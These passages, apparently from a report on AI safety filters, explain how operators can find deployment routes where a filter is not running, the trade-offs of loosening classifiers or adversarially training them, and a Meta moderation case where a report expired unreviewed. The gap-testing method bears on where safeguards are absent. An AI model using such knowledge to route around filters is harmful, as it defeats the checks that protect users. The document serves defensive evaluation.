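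Training a filter also doesn't help where the filter isn't running. An operator can find these gaps by setting the filters to block a harmless test phrase, then sending it through every app, website, contractor platform and internal tool. If the phrase gets an answer or leaves no entry in the log, that route is unprotected. Such gaps are another reason to test each way of offering a model separately, as GovAI recommends.

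Loosening a filter can be reasonable if the old setting mostly blocked legitimate users, such as students and nurses, because safety may then fall only slightly. A more accurate classifier would let an operator reduce false alarms without missing more attacks, but adversarial training does not reliably improve accuracy. It can increase errors on unaltered images, as it did for Pang and colleagues. Anthropic's new classifier for Fable 5 also produced more false alarms.

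Human review can fail even when a user notices the problem. Columbia Global Freedom of Expression's *Explicit AI Images of Female Public Figures* (2024) describes an AI-generated image on Instagram that a user reported as pornography. Meta's system closed the report after 48 hours without anyone looking at it, then automatically closed the appeal. Meta removed the image and added it to a bank used to find further copies only after the Oversight Board selected the case. A better classifier might have caught the image earlier or given reviewers fewer false alarms, but preventing reports from expiring unread requires more reviewers or a rule that keeps unread reports open.
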